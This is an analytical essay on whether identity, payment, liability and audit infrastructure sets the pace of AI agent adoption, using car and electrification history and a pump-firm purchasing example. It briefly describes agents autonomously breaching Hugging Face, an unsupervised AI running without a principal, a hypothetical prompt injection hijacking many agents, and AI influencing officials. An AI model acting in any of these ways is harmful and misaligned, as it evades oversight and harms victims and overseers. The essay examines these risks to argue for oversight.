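# Does infrastructure set the pace for AI agents? Identity, payments, liability, logs and audits

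## What agents depend on, and what cars waited for

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking actions, such as running code, using websites or buying goods, with little step-by-step human direction. For example, an agent can order a seal for a pump, while a chatbot can explain which seal fits.

An AI agent acts on other people's systems and with somebody's money, so it needs things that a chatbot can do without: ways to prove whom it acts for, ways to pay, rules on who is liable for harm, records of what it did, and people able to check those records. Economists call these complements, the things a technology needs alongside it to be useful, as cars need roads. People who study agents disagree about how far these complements, rather than the models' abilities, determine how fast agents spread. They also disagree about whether the complements that let agents act are maturing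 faster than those that let people monitor and correct the agents.

### A purchasing agent and its needs

A small firm that repairs industrial pumps needs a set of made-to-measure seals. The office manager asks an agent to find a supplier, spend no more than $2,000 and get delivery by Friday. The firm is the principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts. The provider is the company that builds or supplies the agent, or the model inside it. The deployer is whoever puts the agent to work. Here the firm is both principal and deployer, but these are often different parties. When an online shop offers its customers a shopping agent, the shop is the deployer and each customer is a principal.

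The job runs roughly like this:

1. The manager hands over limited authority. This is delegation, and the word also covers an agent that passes part of its job to another agent. The limits have to exist in a form that other systems can check, since a bank cannot see what the manager typed into a chat window.
2. The agent looks for a supplier. It needs access to catalogues, prices and the firm's own stock list. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects agents to tools, is one route. Working through a supplier's ordinary website is another.
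3. The agent places the order. Before cutting any material, the supplier wants to know which business stands behind the request. If the supplier has a sales agent of its own, the two agents need a common format, such as Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which connects agents to each other.
4. The agent pays. It needs a credential that does not open the firm's whole bank account, and perhaps a mandate: a signed record of what a user has authorised an agent to buy, and within what limits.
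5. The seals turn out to be the wrong size. Now the firm needs a trace, a linked record of the steps the agent took in one task, across the systems it touched. It also needs a way to cancel and a rule on who bears the loss. If firm and supplier disagree, they need somebody outside both who can get at the record and understand it.

These needs differ in importance. A gate is a complement whose absence stops a use altogether. If no supplier accepts orders from software, the agent cannot buy seals, however capable it is. If suppliers accept such orders but the manager has to telephone each one to confirm, the firm can still use the agent at a higher cost, so the missing complement only slows the use. A firm that complains of poor infrastructure could be describing either situation, but only a gate supports the stronger claim that agents cannot spread until somebody builds the missing piece.

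### Sorting the tools

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposed the term "agent infrastructure" for technical systems and shared protocols outside an agent that shape how it interacts with its surroundings. The term excludes the computers a model runs on and training that makes it follow instructions better. The paper draws a comparison with road safety, where a driving course changes the driver, while traffic lights, roundabouts and speed cameras change the conditions for every driver.

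They give this infrastructure three functions. One is attribution, which means tying actions and properties to a particular agent, its user or somebody else. Identity binding, for instance, means checking a person's or company's legal identity and then linking it to the agent or its actions, much as a number plate and a registry link a car to a driver. The name need not be public, since a trusted intermediary could hold it and release it when someone brings a legal claim. An agent ID would carry certificates confirming such things as the tools the agent can access or the autonomy its user has allowed it. Each ID would belong to a single running instance, so that a supplier could tell the pump firm's agent from thousands of copies of the same product working for other people.

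Another function is shaping interactions. This includes separate channels for agent traffic, protocols for agents to talk to each other, and devices such as escrow that hold both sides to a bargain. It also includes "oversight layers", which flag a doubtful action and let a person, or a trusted automated system, reject it. The remaining function is detecting and remedying harm, through incident reports and rollbacks, which void or undo what an agent has done.

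This scheme sorts tools by what they do, but judging whether oversight is lagging requires sorting them by what they make possible. Deployment infrastructure is the shared systems and rules that let an agent act, such as tool access, credentials and payments. Oversight infrastructure is the shared systems and rules that let people see, trace, check, stop or remedy what an agent does. Many tools belong to both. Identity binding, for example, makes a supplier more willing to take the pump firm's order, and it also gives the supplier somebody to pursue if the order goes wrong. Chan and colleagues recommend it for both reasons. Any count of deployment tools against oversight tools therefore depends partly on how one classifies the shared tools.

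Oversight also differs by who does it. The firm running the agent provides inside oversight, while counterparties, auditors, insurers, courts or authorities provide outside oversight. Inside oversight cannot replace outside oversight, because the pump firm has more reason to catch errors that cost it money than errors that cost its supplier money.

The two also spread differently. Chan and colleagues point out that oversight layers and rollbacks are useful even if few firms adopt them, whereas an agent ID is worth little until other parties recognise it. This seems only half right for rollbacks. The pump firm can restore its own stock database without asking anyone, but it needs the bank to reverse a payment and the supplier to cancel an order. Still, a firm can build much of its inside oversight alone, while outside oversight usually needs agreement between organisations that have no particular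 reason to hurry.

People work out much of that agreement for internet protocols at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains many of the internet's core standards. A proposal typically begins as an individual draft, which anyone may submit and which carries no endorsement. The IETF may then hold a "Birds of a Feather" session to find out whether enough people want to work on the problem. If they do, it may set up a working group, whose text may eventually become a published standard. A company that describes its agent protocol as "submitted to the IETF" may only have uploaded a draft.

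Early choices can be hard to undo. Networks use the Border Gateway Protocol to tell each other which addresses they can reach, but the protocol does not check that the information is true. In 2008 a Pakistani internet provider tried to block YouTube within the country and accidentally brought it down worldwide. A verifiable version of the protocol exists, but networks have been slow to adopt it, partly because switching brings little benefit until many others have done it. Chan and colleagues present the episode as a warning about agent protocols. It is only one case, and the car provides a much longer record of what happens when a technology spreads before its safeguards do.

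### The car in the United States

The United States had about 8,000 cars in 1900, nearly all in big cities and owned by the wealthy, according to the Federal Highway Administration's *Our Nation’s Highways 2026* (2026). Motor vehicle registrations reached 468,500 in 1910, 9.2 million in 1920 and 26.7 million in 1930, according to the agency's *State Motor Vehicle Registrations, by Years, 1900 - 1995* (1997). That report uses "numerous estimates" to complete the series, so the exact early numbers are less reliable than the trend.

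Roads are the complement people usually think of first. A federal inventory of 1904 found 2.15 million miles of public road, of which 7 per cent had been improved, usually with gravel. Congress gave no substantial help until the Federal Aid Road Act of 1916, when Americans already had 3.6 million registered vehicles. The North Carolina Department of Transportation's *Federal-Aid Highway Program* puts the initial federal sum at $75 million, with the states paying half the cost of the work. Congress acted partly because of cars. The article *Federal Aid Road Act of 1916* lists the rise of the automobile, pressure from farmers and a Supreme Court decision among the developments that changed minds there. A 1921 act had each state choose a connected system of main roads, up to 7 per cent of its highways. Even in 1941, with 34.9 million vehicles registered, about 82 per cent of road and street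 mileage remained unpaved, according to figures in the federal table *Public Road and Street Length, 1941 - 1995* (1997).

Cars in general, then, did not have to wait for good roads. But national mileage figures overstate how bad the roads were for most motorists. The 1904 inventory left out city streets, where most of the early cars were, and traffic always concentrates on a small part of the network. In 2024, according to the Federal Highway Administration, interstates made up about 1 per cent of public road miles and carried about a quarter of the travel. Cars spread first where the roads were good enough for them, and poor roads probably did hold back some uses, such as regular long-distance haulage or driving from a remote farm in a wet spring.

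Motorists did not have to wait for filling stations, even though their cars could not run without petrol. They bought it in steel cans from general stores or by the pitcher from repair garages (Melaina 2007, *Turn of the century refueling*). The oil industry could deliver petrol through the network it had spent decades building for lamp kerosene. Standard Oil alone had more than 3,500 local depots in 1906, each typically serving a radius of about 12 miles. Petrol was also plentiful. Producers made about 7 million barrels in 1905, of which cars burned about 600,000, and refineries sometimes dumped unwanted petrol into rivers.

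The number of filling stations grew from about 15,000 in 1920 to 121,513 in 1929, well after car numbers had begun to climb steeply around 1910. Melaina concludes that these makeshift methods kept worries about fuel from holding back sales, and links the boom to the lower prices that mass production brought. Cars needed fuel, but the older kerosene trade could already supply it. Ordinary websites, passwords and saved card numbers may be doing for agents what kerosene depots did for cars. Chan and colleagues note that agents already use existing software interfaces, and that a normal login ties an agent's actions to a user's account. To the extent that these substitutes work, the lack of purpose-built infrastructure is weak evidence that agents cannot spread.

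The safety complements followed a different timetable. The federal table *Year of First State Driver License Law and First Driver Examination* (1997) dates the earliest licence laws to 1903, in Massachusetts and Missouri, and the earliest state driving test to 1908, in Rhode Island. Six of the 48 states tested ordinary drivers by 1920 and thirteen by 1930. Missouri licensed drivers for 49 years before it examined them. According to the Federal Highway Administration, it was 1954 before every state required a licence and 1959 before every state required a test. Massachusetts made liability insurance compulsory in 1927, and New York was the next state to do so, in 1956. Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act in 1966, and most of the initial federal standards for new cars took effect in 1968.

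| Complement | Date | Vehicles registered that year |
|---|---|---|
| First state driver licence laws | 1903 | 33,000 |
| First state driving test | 1908 | 198,000 |
| Federal Aid Road Act | 1916 | 3.6 million |
| About 15,000 filling stations | 1920 | 9.2 million |
| First compulsory liability insurance | 1927 | 23.3 million |
| Driving tests in every state | 1959 | 71.4 million |
| Federal vehicle safety act | 1966 | 93.9 million |

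Safety measures mostly came later than the things that enabled driving, but the order was not neat. Eleven states had licence laws before the federal road act of 1916 and before filling stations became widespread. Licences and registration gave states an early way to identify drivers and car owners, but tests of competence, compensation for victims and safety standards for cars took decades longer. One plausible reason is that registration was cheap to run and brought in fees, which gave states their own motive for it. If agents follow the same course, working identity schemes could appear soon, but they would be little evidence of when the harder parts of oversight will arrive.

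It is difficult to say how much harm the delay did. The Federal Highway Administration's *Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities, 1900 - 2024* (2026) gives 45.33 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles in 1909, the worst year in the series, 5.50 in 1966 and 1.19 in 2024. The rate had already fallen by 88 per cent before Congress acted, so the federal standards cannot explain that part of the improvement. It fell by an average of 3.6 per cent a year from 1909 to 1966 and by 2.6 per cent a year afterwards. Roads, cars, drivers and medicine all improved over the century, and a national death rate does not show how much each contributed.

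Some evidence does support the view that the act ended a stall. The death rate rose from 4.92 in 1961 to 5.50 in 1966, then dropped to 3.43 by 1975, although the fuel shortage and lower speed limits of 1974 make it harder to tell how much the act contributed. While the rate fell overall between 1909 and 1966, annual deaths rose from 1,174 to 50,894 because Americans drove more than 350 times as far. Agents could likewise become more reliable at each task while the total harm they do grows.

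### When a deployer goes ahead

Before compulsory insurance, if a motorist with no money injured a pedestrian, the pedestrian bore the cost, so the motorist could ignore that cost when deciding whether to drive. A simple rule shows how the same thing can happen with agents.

Let *s* be the saving per task from using an agent. Let *p* be the chance of a harmful failure, *L* the loss from such a failure that nobody can undo, *e* the share of that loss falling on outsiders who cannot recover it, and *h* the cost of checking the agent's work. The deployer goes ahead when

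*s* > *p* × *L* × (1 − *e*) + *h*

but society gains only when

*s* > *p* × *L* + *h*

The two conditions differ by *p* × *L* × *e*, the expected loss that the deployer can leave to other people. Unlike the factors in these formulas, a gate is required for the agent to do the task at all, so when one is missing there is no saving to weigh.

Suppose the pump firm saves $4 of staff time on each order, checking an order costs $1, and one order in 500 goes badly wrong (*p* = 0.002), wasting $2,000 of made-to-measure seals. These numbers are invented to show how the rule works.

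| Situation | *L* | *e* | Cost to the firm per task | Cost to society per task | Outcome with *s* = $4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The firm bears every loss | $2,000 | 0 | $5 | $5 | No deployment |
| Reversible payments halve the loss | $1,000 | 0 | $3 | $3 | Deployment; society gains $1 |
| Outsiders bear half the loss | $2,000 | 0.5 | $3 | $5 | Deployment; society loses $1 |

With reversible payments, the firm deploys the agent, makes $1 a task, and leaves no one worse off. If half the loss falls on outsiders, such as suppliers who have cut seals for orders that the firm later disowns, the firm still deploys the agent and makes $1 a task, but the suppliers lose $2. The firm's accounts look the same either way, so we cannot tell from a rise in the number of firms using agents alone whether infrastructure has made agents safer or firms have found someone else to carry the risk. With these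 numbers, the firm will go ahead if a little over a quarter of the loss falls on outsiders.

The rule also explains why some oversight tools speed up adoption and others can slow it. A rollback that works reduces *L*, and a clear trace can reduce *h* because the manager spends less time reconstructing what happened. Both make deployment more attractive. Identity binding and liability rules can reduce *e* by giving the supplier someone to claim against, which makes deployment less attractive to a firm that had been leaving its losses to others. In the example, reducing *e* from 0.5 to zero stops the deployment, and society is $1 a task better off. Identity binding can also speed up adoption if it makes more suppliers willing to take orders from agents.

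A firm also has less reason to check orders when outsiders bear some of the losses. If a $1 check prevents eight bad orders in every 10,000 and the firm bears every loss, the check saves it $1.60 an order and is worth paying for. If outsiders bear half the losses, the check saves the firm only 80 cents an order, and a firm that counts only its own losses would drop it.

Even a rollback may only appear to reduce the loss. Reversing a payment undoes much of the loss if the seals are standard and the supplier can restock them. But if the seals are made to measure and useless to anyone else, the reversal only moves the loss from the firm to the supplier, so *e* rises and *L* stays the same. Chan and colleagues also worry about moral hazard, since easy rollbacks may lead developers and users to take less care, at the expense of whoever runs the rollback system. They suggest insurance terms, such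 as premiums and deductibles, that leave some of the cost with the user.

When a fraudster deploys an agent, nearly all the loss falls on other people, so *e* is close to 1 and the deployer's condition reduces to *s* > *h*. The fraudster then has little reason to spend much on checking. Missing safeguards can therefore keep a careful firm from using agents while having little effect on a criminal. Chan and colleagues likewise observe that barriers to beneficial adoption may not matter much to motivated malicious actors.

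The rule treats *p* as known, though a firm trying a new agent may have little idea of it, and it ignores benefits to anyone but the deployer. It also considers only averages. A small firm may refuse an agent that saves money on average if one rare mistake could ruin the firm, though insurance could make it willing to use the agent. But a firm with few assets may accept that risk, because if it goes bankrupt, its creditors and victims bear whatever losses it can't pay.

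## Four views on whether infrastructure sets the pace

Whether an agent is worth using for one firm depends on savings, losses and the cost of checking. Forecasting how fast agents will spread through a whole economy also requires judging how much must change around them first. Some people expect a long wait while firms and institutions reorganise. Others expect a short one, because agents can use the websites, accounts and payment cards that people already have. People also disagree about oversight. Some think it is falling behind, while others think that companies selling agents will pay for much of it anyway, because their customers want agents they can control.

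### Complements set the pace

The usual example is the electrification of factories. In *Computer and Dynamo*, the economic historian Paul David compared the computer with the dynamo, an electric generator, to explain why rapid innovation in computing had brought such disappointing gains in productivity. Gains in factories had also been slow to arrive. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) reports that American manufacturing output relative to capital and labour grew by less than 1 per cent a year for about three decades, and then by more than 5 per cent a year between 1919 and 1929.

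Steam or water power had driven factory machines through heavy shafts and belts. At first, many owners kept the shafts and added electric motors, each turning a section of shafting that drove a group of machines. The larger gains came when every machine had its own motor. Without overhead shafts to support, a factory could be a light, single-storey building with its machines set out in the order the work required, and the owner could alter one department without stopping the others. But that usually meant building a new plant, and most owners had old ones that still worked. David and Wright attribute the slow pace of electrification before the 1920s largely to replacement of those plants being unprofitable. The price of electricity also mattered, and it fell substantially in real terms only after 1914–17.

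For most factories, then, the old plant made switching to electricity more expensive but didn't prevent it. Electricity already supplied just over half the power in American manufacturing in 1919, and nearly 80 per cent by 1929. An owner who put a motor on the old shafts got some of the benefit without a new building, much as the pump firm gets some benefit from an agent whose orders the manager confirms by telephone. David and Wright also attribute part of the gains of the 1920s to changes in the labour market that had little to do with electricity. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and industrial wages were 50 to 70 per cent higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier. Employers responded by hiring more selectively and keeping workers longer.

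Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, built a general model of this kind of delay. Economists usually calculate productivity growth as a remainder:

growth in output = (capital's share × growth in capital) + (labour's share × growth in labour) + productivity growth

Productivity is measured as the part of output that recorded capital and labour don't explain. But a firm adopting a new technology also spends heavily on work that the national accounts mostly miss, such as redesigning its procedures and training its staff. Suppose ten of a firm's hundred employees spend a year on this. Recorded output falls by about a tenth while recorded inputs stay the same, so the firm looks less productive even though it has built something valuable. When the new procedures take effect, output rises without any recorded investment, so the firm's productivity appears to grow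 faster than it really does. Plotted over time, the error in measured productivity falls and then rises, roughly in the shape of a J.

The published version, by Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021), estimates that counting the hidden investments tied to computer hardware and software raises US productivity at the end of 2017 to 15.9 per cent above the official level. The method infers these investments by comparing a firm's stock market value with the assets on its books, so the estimate relies on share prices being roughly right.

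Both studies are good evidence that a powerful technology can take decades to pay off, but weaker evidence that agents will spread slowly. A firm in the dip of the J-curve has already adopted the technology and is spending money to make it work. Most of the complements in these studies are also inside the firm, such as floor plans, procedures and skills. Neither study shows that a technology has to wait for shared systems like those agents may need, such as a way for strangers to check whom an agent acts for.

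In *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply the same history to AI. They argue that inventing AI methods, building products, deciding to use those products, and the wider spread of that use are separate stages, each with its own speed limit. In high-stakes work, safety is a large part of that limit. A sepsis prediction tool from the hospital software company Epic did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which is of no use to a doctor who hasn't yet spotted it. Elsewhere the limit is how fast people change their habits and organisations change their routines, which they expect to take decades. Developers also cannot easily let an agent learn from thousands of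 bad travel bookings, because each one costs too much, even though it is far less serious than a car crash.

They think better models would not remove most of these limits. In a later guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they explain that many of the limits lie outside the AI system, so an AI that improved its own design would still face them. This makes their view hard to test over a year or two, because neither a breakthrough nor a disappointing model would be strong evidence for or against it. They accept that their whole thesis might be wrong, and say this is more likely if AI systems learn to improve themselves.

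Andrew Shikiar makes a narrower version of the argument, which is easier to check. Shikiar heads the FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys, a replacement for passwords. In the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026), Shikiar argues that agents are already capable enough to negotiate and buy, but are held back because merchants and banks cannot reliably confirm that a real person approved the purchase. The result, Shikiar argues, is plenty of pilots but "hesitation every time the stakes get high enough to matter". Shikiar cites online shopping as a precedent, arguing that it grew large only after encryption and the browser's padlock symbol gave customers a reason to trust an unfamiliar website with a card number.

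But Shikiar also mentions a precedent that supports the opposite view. American payment cards long relied on magnetic stripes, which didn't secure individual transactions, and the industry moved to chips only after fraud losses had passed $16 billion. Shikiar offers this as a warning against delay, but it also shows a payment system becoming enormous without a basic safeguard, because banks and merchants could treat the fraud as a cost of doing business. Agent purchases could grow in the same way if fraud stays low enough for somebody to absorb the losses.

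Technology chiefs have similar complaints about agents inside their companies, according to a writer for O'Reilly, the technology publisher. They say they can't trust agents with their data, and rarely complain that agents aren't smart enough to work with it. The writer blames a lack of systems for managing identity, permissions, records and accountability. The writer's company, Redpanda, is building such systems, and Shikiar's organisation develops standards for them, so both have an interest in this diagnosis, though they may also know the problem better than most.

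### Agents spread without waiting

One reason to expect agents to spread much faster than the dynamo did is that an agent can arrive as a software update on computers a firm already owns, whereas factory owners had to replace buildings to get the most from electricity. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the fast-moving scenario *AI 2027*, argues for rapid adoption in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor.

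The forecasters think the boldest adopters set the pace, and that Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most cautious ones. A hospital that wanted a sepsis predictor had to hold meetings, sign a contract, connect the tool to its systems and train its doctors, whereas a doctor who wants a language model's opinion on a treatment plan can just type in the plan. The forecasters cite a study in which 76 per cent of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and say this use "mostly bypassed institutions". In their view, general models fit into existing work about as easily as a human assistant does. A lawyer who knows how to consult a paralegal already knows roughly how to consult a model, and many people consult models against their employer's rules.

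The forecasters also care more about who adopts AI than about how many people do, and the adopters that matter most in their scenario are AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies are lightly regulated and very good at using their own products, so few of the usual obstacles slow them down. If AI speeds up AI research, the resulting systems could help clear obstacles elsewhere, for instance by influencing officials to cut red tape. This is where the forecasters differ most from Narayanan and Kapoor, who doubt that more capable AI can do much about external obstacles.

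Much of the argument over speed depends on what counts as use. Narayanan and Kapoor write in the AI as Normal Technology guide that "deployment is not diffusion". Putting a tool in front of millions of people takes a day, but reveals little about how often they use it or what for. An American Medical Association survey found that most doctors used AI, but this included software that transcribes dictated notes. About 12 per cent in 2024 said they asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11 per cent the year before. The 12 and 76 per cent figures evidently come from surveys that measured different things, and both surveys are too old to describe today's agents. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that instant deployment has removed one bottleneck, though they think it has made diffusion only slightly faster.

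A more basic problem with using doctors as evidence about agents is that a doctor reads a chatbot's answer and then decides what to do. The chatbot doesn't need an account at the pharmacy or a way to pay for the drugs. So the forecasters' best evidence shows that AI spreads quickly where it needs few complements. Some agents also need few. A coding agent, for example, can work on files its user already controls, with permissions the user already has. But the pump firm's purchasing agent also needs the cooperation of a supplier that has never heard of it.

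People already use substitutes for purpose-built agent infrastructure. Shikiar acknowledges that agents are already booking travel and completing purchases. According to the O'Reilly article, the vast majority of agent deployments use none of the purpose-built tools for identity, permissions or tracing. Many agents log in with shared keys or service accounts, and companies adapt the access systems they built for employees.

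These makeshift arrangements resemble the petrol that early motorists bought by the pitcher, except that garage owners were glad to sell petrol, while website owners may not want an agent's business. Alan Chan, in *What Role Should Governments Play in Providing AI Agent Infrastructure?*, points out that sites already try to block bots that copy their content or post spam, and that the companies selling those defences have strong reasons to adapt them for use against agents. Kapoor and Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, note that CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that sites use to keep bots out, have affected agents' scores in tests on the web. An agent that relies on a site failing to notice it could suddenly lose access.

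### Oversight is falling behind

Borrowed logins can also make it hard for people harmed by an agent to find out who sent it. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) write that "we still lack the infrastructure to identify, track, and control today's agents". Hadfield is a professor of AI alignment at Johns Hopkins University, and the other two work at the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation. Their article draws on an August 2026 workshop of 25 people from universities, AI companies, industry, regulators and standards bodies.

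Hadfield and her co-authors start from a recent cyberattack in which OpenAI agents, acting autonomously, breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Investigators eventually traced the agents to OpenAI. Hadfield and her co-authors worry about cases where tracing would be harder, because the person who sent the agent has covered their tracks, or because an AI with no human principal is running on computers that nobody watches closely. The victim would then have no one to claim against. They propose agent IDs, regular reports on how models behave in use, and limits on agents' access to money. They also consider whether agents should have legal personhood.

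Payments are Hadfield and colleagues' clearest example of deployment tools getting ahead. Many protocols now standardise how an agent pays and make its transactions easier to observe. In their view, these protocols don't address the problem of an agent that accumulates money faster than regulators can respond. A seller can be sure that a payment is authorised even if no one notices what the agent is doing across a thousand sellers.

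People who expect slow adoption can accept much of this. In May 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan observed that an attacker can cause harm without going through the slow process of organisational adoption. A hospital has to satisfy its regulator and retrain its staff before it relies on an agent, while a fraudster can start using one immediately. Misuse could therefore grow quickly even while careful users adopt agents slowly, as the deployer's rule also implies.

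The history of finance gives some support for expecting oversight to come late. Chan recalls that American regulators standardised circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too sharply, after the stock market crash of 1987. The United States set up its Financial Stability Oversight Council, which looks for risks across the whole financial system, only after the crisis of 2008. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the new curbs on trading that followed the "Flash Crash" of 2010. These cases cannot show how often oversight comes late, because people remember disasters and may overlook safeguards that prevented them.

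Oversight tools may also be immature without lagging behind deployment tools. Shikiar complains that merchants cannot yet verify an agent's authority to buy, which is a gap in deployment infrastructure as much as in oversight. If both kinds of tool are at an early stage, showing a lag requires comparing them. The Hugging Face case is also mixed evidence, since investigators found the source without a general system of agent IDs. Hadfield and colleagues say that their ID proposal would need no new law or government body. It could begin with existing and proposed standards, which already support limited and revocable authority, proof of what a user meant to buy, and durable records.

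The problem would then be adoption more than invention. That is only somewhat reassuring, because networks have been slow to adopt the verifiable Border Gateway Protocol.

### Demand for deployment pays for oversight

Chan, who was also the lead author of *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, expects private companies to build most of what agents need, including much of the oversight, because people will hesitate to use an agent they cannot control. A company selling agents therefore has a commercial reason to offer limited permissions that the user can revoke, previews of an agent's next actions, undo functions, and alerts when an agent seems to have misread its instructions. A spending limit lets the pump firm's manager have an agent buy seals, and caps the damage if it orders the wrong ones.

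Website owners have their own reasons to pay for oversight. A review site loses its value if readers suspect that bots wrote the reviews, so it may demand proof of a real person's identity. An online shop wants to admit agents that buy things and keep out those that overload its servers. Either could require agents to identify themselves to enter. Chan also cites the encryption of web traffic, which private companies promoted. Encryption once placed a noticeable load on computers, but better processors reduced that load.

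Chan thinks only one gap clearly requires government action. If a business wants its agent to present an official ID to a supplier, the government has to let the supplier's software check that the ID is genuine. Chan recommends that governments monitor the other gaps and step in if problems appear. For example, a company whose interests diverge from its customers' might set default spending limits too high or make some actions hard to undo. Credit cards had a similar problem, and regulation made it easier for cardholders to dispute fraudulent charges.

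Chan is less confident about tools that mainly protect people other than the buyer. Suppose several businesses use the same company's agent to manage their stock. An attacker could take over all of these agents at once by planting a prompt injection (text written to hijack any AI that reads it) on a supplier's website. The businesses could catch this sooner if they pooled anonymised reports of what their agents were doing, and a circuit breaker could suspend the agents during an investigation. But a business choosing between two agents has little reason to pay extra for the one that makes other businesses safer.

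Economists would recognise this as a public-goods problem. A public good is one that a person can use without leaving less for others, and that is hard to withhold from people who haven't paid. A warning that a popular agent has a dangerous fault comes close to being one. Let *c* be the cost of making a record, *b* its benefit to the firm that makes it, and *x* its benefit to everybody else. The firm makes the record when *b* > *c*, but society gains from it whenever *b* + *x* > *c*. When *c* lies between *b* and *b* + *x*, the record is worth making, but a firm acting in its own interest won't make it.

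Some invented numbers for the pump firm illustrate which logs it might keep without outside pressure. If a private log costs 2 cents an order and saves the firm 5 cents in time spent working out what went wrong, the firm will keep it. Making the log useful to outsiders costs another 6 cents, because someone independent has to hold a copy that the firm cannot alter, in a format that others can read.

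| Who benefits from the upgraded log | Benefit per order |
|---|---|
| The pump firm, through quicker settlement of disputes | 3 cents |
| Its supplier, for the same reason | 2 cents |
| Other users of the same agent, through early warning of faults | 4 cents |
| Total, against a cost of 6 cents | 9 cents |

The upgrade is worth making, but the firm would lose 3 cents on every order if it paid for it alone. If its supplier contributed 2 cents, the firm would still lose 1 cent. The other users would have to cover the rest, but each of them does better if somebody else pays.

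Unlike ordinary public goods such as street lighting, these records can also be used as evidence against the firm that makes them. If the upgraded log helps suppliers win claims worth 2 cents an order that the firm would otherwise have escaped, the firm's benefit drops to 1 cent. The total benefit is still 9 cents, because suppliers gain what the firm loses, but the firm has even less reason to pay for the upgrade. So a firm may keep excellent logs for its own use and resist every proposal to let outsiders read them. This is the main reason to doubt that demand for inside oversight will produce outside oversight.

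The undersupply isn't inevitable. A large online marketplace gains from the trust of all its suppliers at once, so it may have reason to require records that no single buyer would pay for. AI companies may also cooperate because a spectacular failure would damage the whole industry's reputation. Chan notes that the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, has already helped its members agree to share information. Competition may still limit how much they share, and independent researchers may not see the information. Even so, Chan does not think the case for heavy government involvement has been made, partly because governments may lack the technical skill and people may fear surveillance if the government runs the system.

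### Which views fit together

The fear that oversight is falling behind is compatible with either view of how fast agents will spread. If agents spread quickly through borrowed logins and ordinary websites, oversight has little time to catch up. If careful organisations adopt them slowly, criminals can still get ahead of the defences. The fear is also compatible with most of what Chan says, because companies could supply good controls to their own customers while doing little for everybody else. Chan comes close to predicting this when expressing doubts about systemic risk.

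It fits less well with the strongest form of Shikiar's claim. If merchants refuse expensive purchases until they can verify who approved them, agents cannot make those purchases on a large scale before this oversight tool exists. Those who want to deploy agents would then fund verification, as Chan's argument implies. The greater risk to society would come from uses where nobody has the power or the incentive to refuse.

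Narayanan and Kapoor warn against looking for a halfway point between their account and the one in *AI 2027*, because the two rest on different ideas of how technology changes society. Their warning is fair for the question of what very advanced AI could do to the economy. For agents and their infrastructure, though, the answer can differ by type of agent. Coding agents could spread within a few years while agents that sign contracts could take much longer, so an average of the two timelines would be inaccurate for both.

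### What would settle the disagreements

Three disputes remain that evidence could help to settle.

| Claim in dispute | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing identity, payment or liability rules stop some uses altogether | Capable agents are almost absent from a use until the missing piece arrives, then spread quickly | The use grows on makeshift substitutes, with extra checking or fraud |
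| Oversight tools reach outsiders | Suppliers, victims, auditors and courts can get usable records even when the deployer would rather they didn't | Only the deployer or provider can see the records, or outsiders get them as a favour |
| Oversight tools mature more slowly than deployment tools | Standards for payments and tool access come into wide use while those for tracing and redress remain drafts | Both kinds reach wide use at about the same time, or the same products supply both |

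Surveys are a poor way to settle the first dispute, because managers also complain about missing complements that only slow them down. Comparing uses that differ mainly in the complement at issue is more informative. If Shikiar is right, for example, agents should be common in small, reversible purchases and rare in large ones, and the gap should narrow once merchants can verify consent. If it doesn't, something else was holding buyers back. Unreliability would be an obvious candidate, since Kapoor and Narayanan report that agents' reliability has improved much more slowly than their average accuracy.

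It is easiest to judge whether oversight reaches outsiders after something goes wrong, by looking at who found the cause, whose records they used, how long it took, and whether the injured party got anything back. An agent that a stranger ran for a week on rented computers and then deleted would be a harder test than one that belongs to a large, well-known company. A published standard for logs is little evidence that oversight reaches outsiders until they have used the logs in a dispute.

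Comparisons of speed can mislead when they match unlike things, such as a payment protocol that one company can release on its own and an auditing rule that needs a legislature. It is better to compare drafts with other drafts, and tools in use with other tools in use. Identity systems and other tools that support both agents' activity and its oversight have to be counted under both. Even a fair comparison may show that oversight started later and has since moved at the same speed, so the delay stays the same length. That delay could still do growing harm, because two years matters more when agents place a million orders a day than when they place a thousand.

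## How widely agents are deployed, and what holds firms back

Comparing different uses of agents requires knowing where they are already deployed. Most adoption figures are a poor guide because they count any use of AI. A firm that uses a chatbot to tidy its emails counts the same as one whose agent orders parts.

### Surveys of firms and workers

In its Business Trends and Outlook Survey, the US Census Bureau asks a sample of about 1.2 million businesses whether they used AI in any of their functions during the previous two weeks. Between December 2025 and early May 2026, 17 to 20 per cent said they had, according to the bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* puts the share at about a quarter by December 2026.

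*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) looks more closely at the winter of 2025–26, using answers from about 117,000 businesses, roughly a tenth of those asked. Firms that used AI made up 18 per cent of businesses but 32 per cent of employment. In 23 per cent of firms, workers used AI for their own tasks, sometimes when the firm itself had not adopted it. That fits the AI Futures Project's point that people can start using AI before their institutions do.

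Estimates of AI adoption depend partly on how surveys measure it. The Census figure was around 9 per cent in mid-2025 and appeared to double by the end of the year. Some of that increase may come from a change in wording. In November the bureau stopped asking about AI in "producing goods or services" and began asking about "any of its business functions", as the Federal Reserve (2026) notes. The Federal Reserve's list of surveys also includes an employment-weighted figure of 78 per cent, more than twice the Census equivalent. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* gives one reason why survey results differ. The Census asks a single general question, while a European survey asks about eight specific technologies, which probably reminds people of uses they would otherwise forget to mention.

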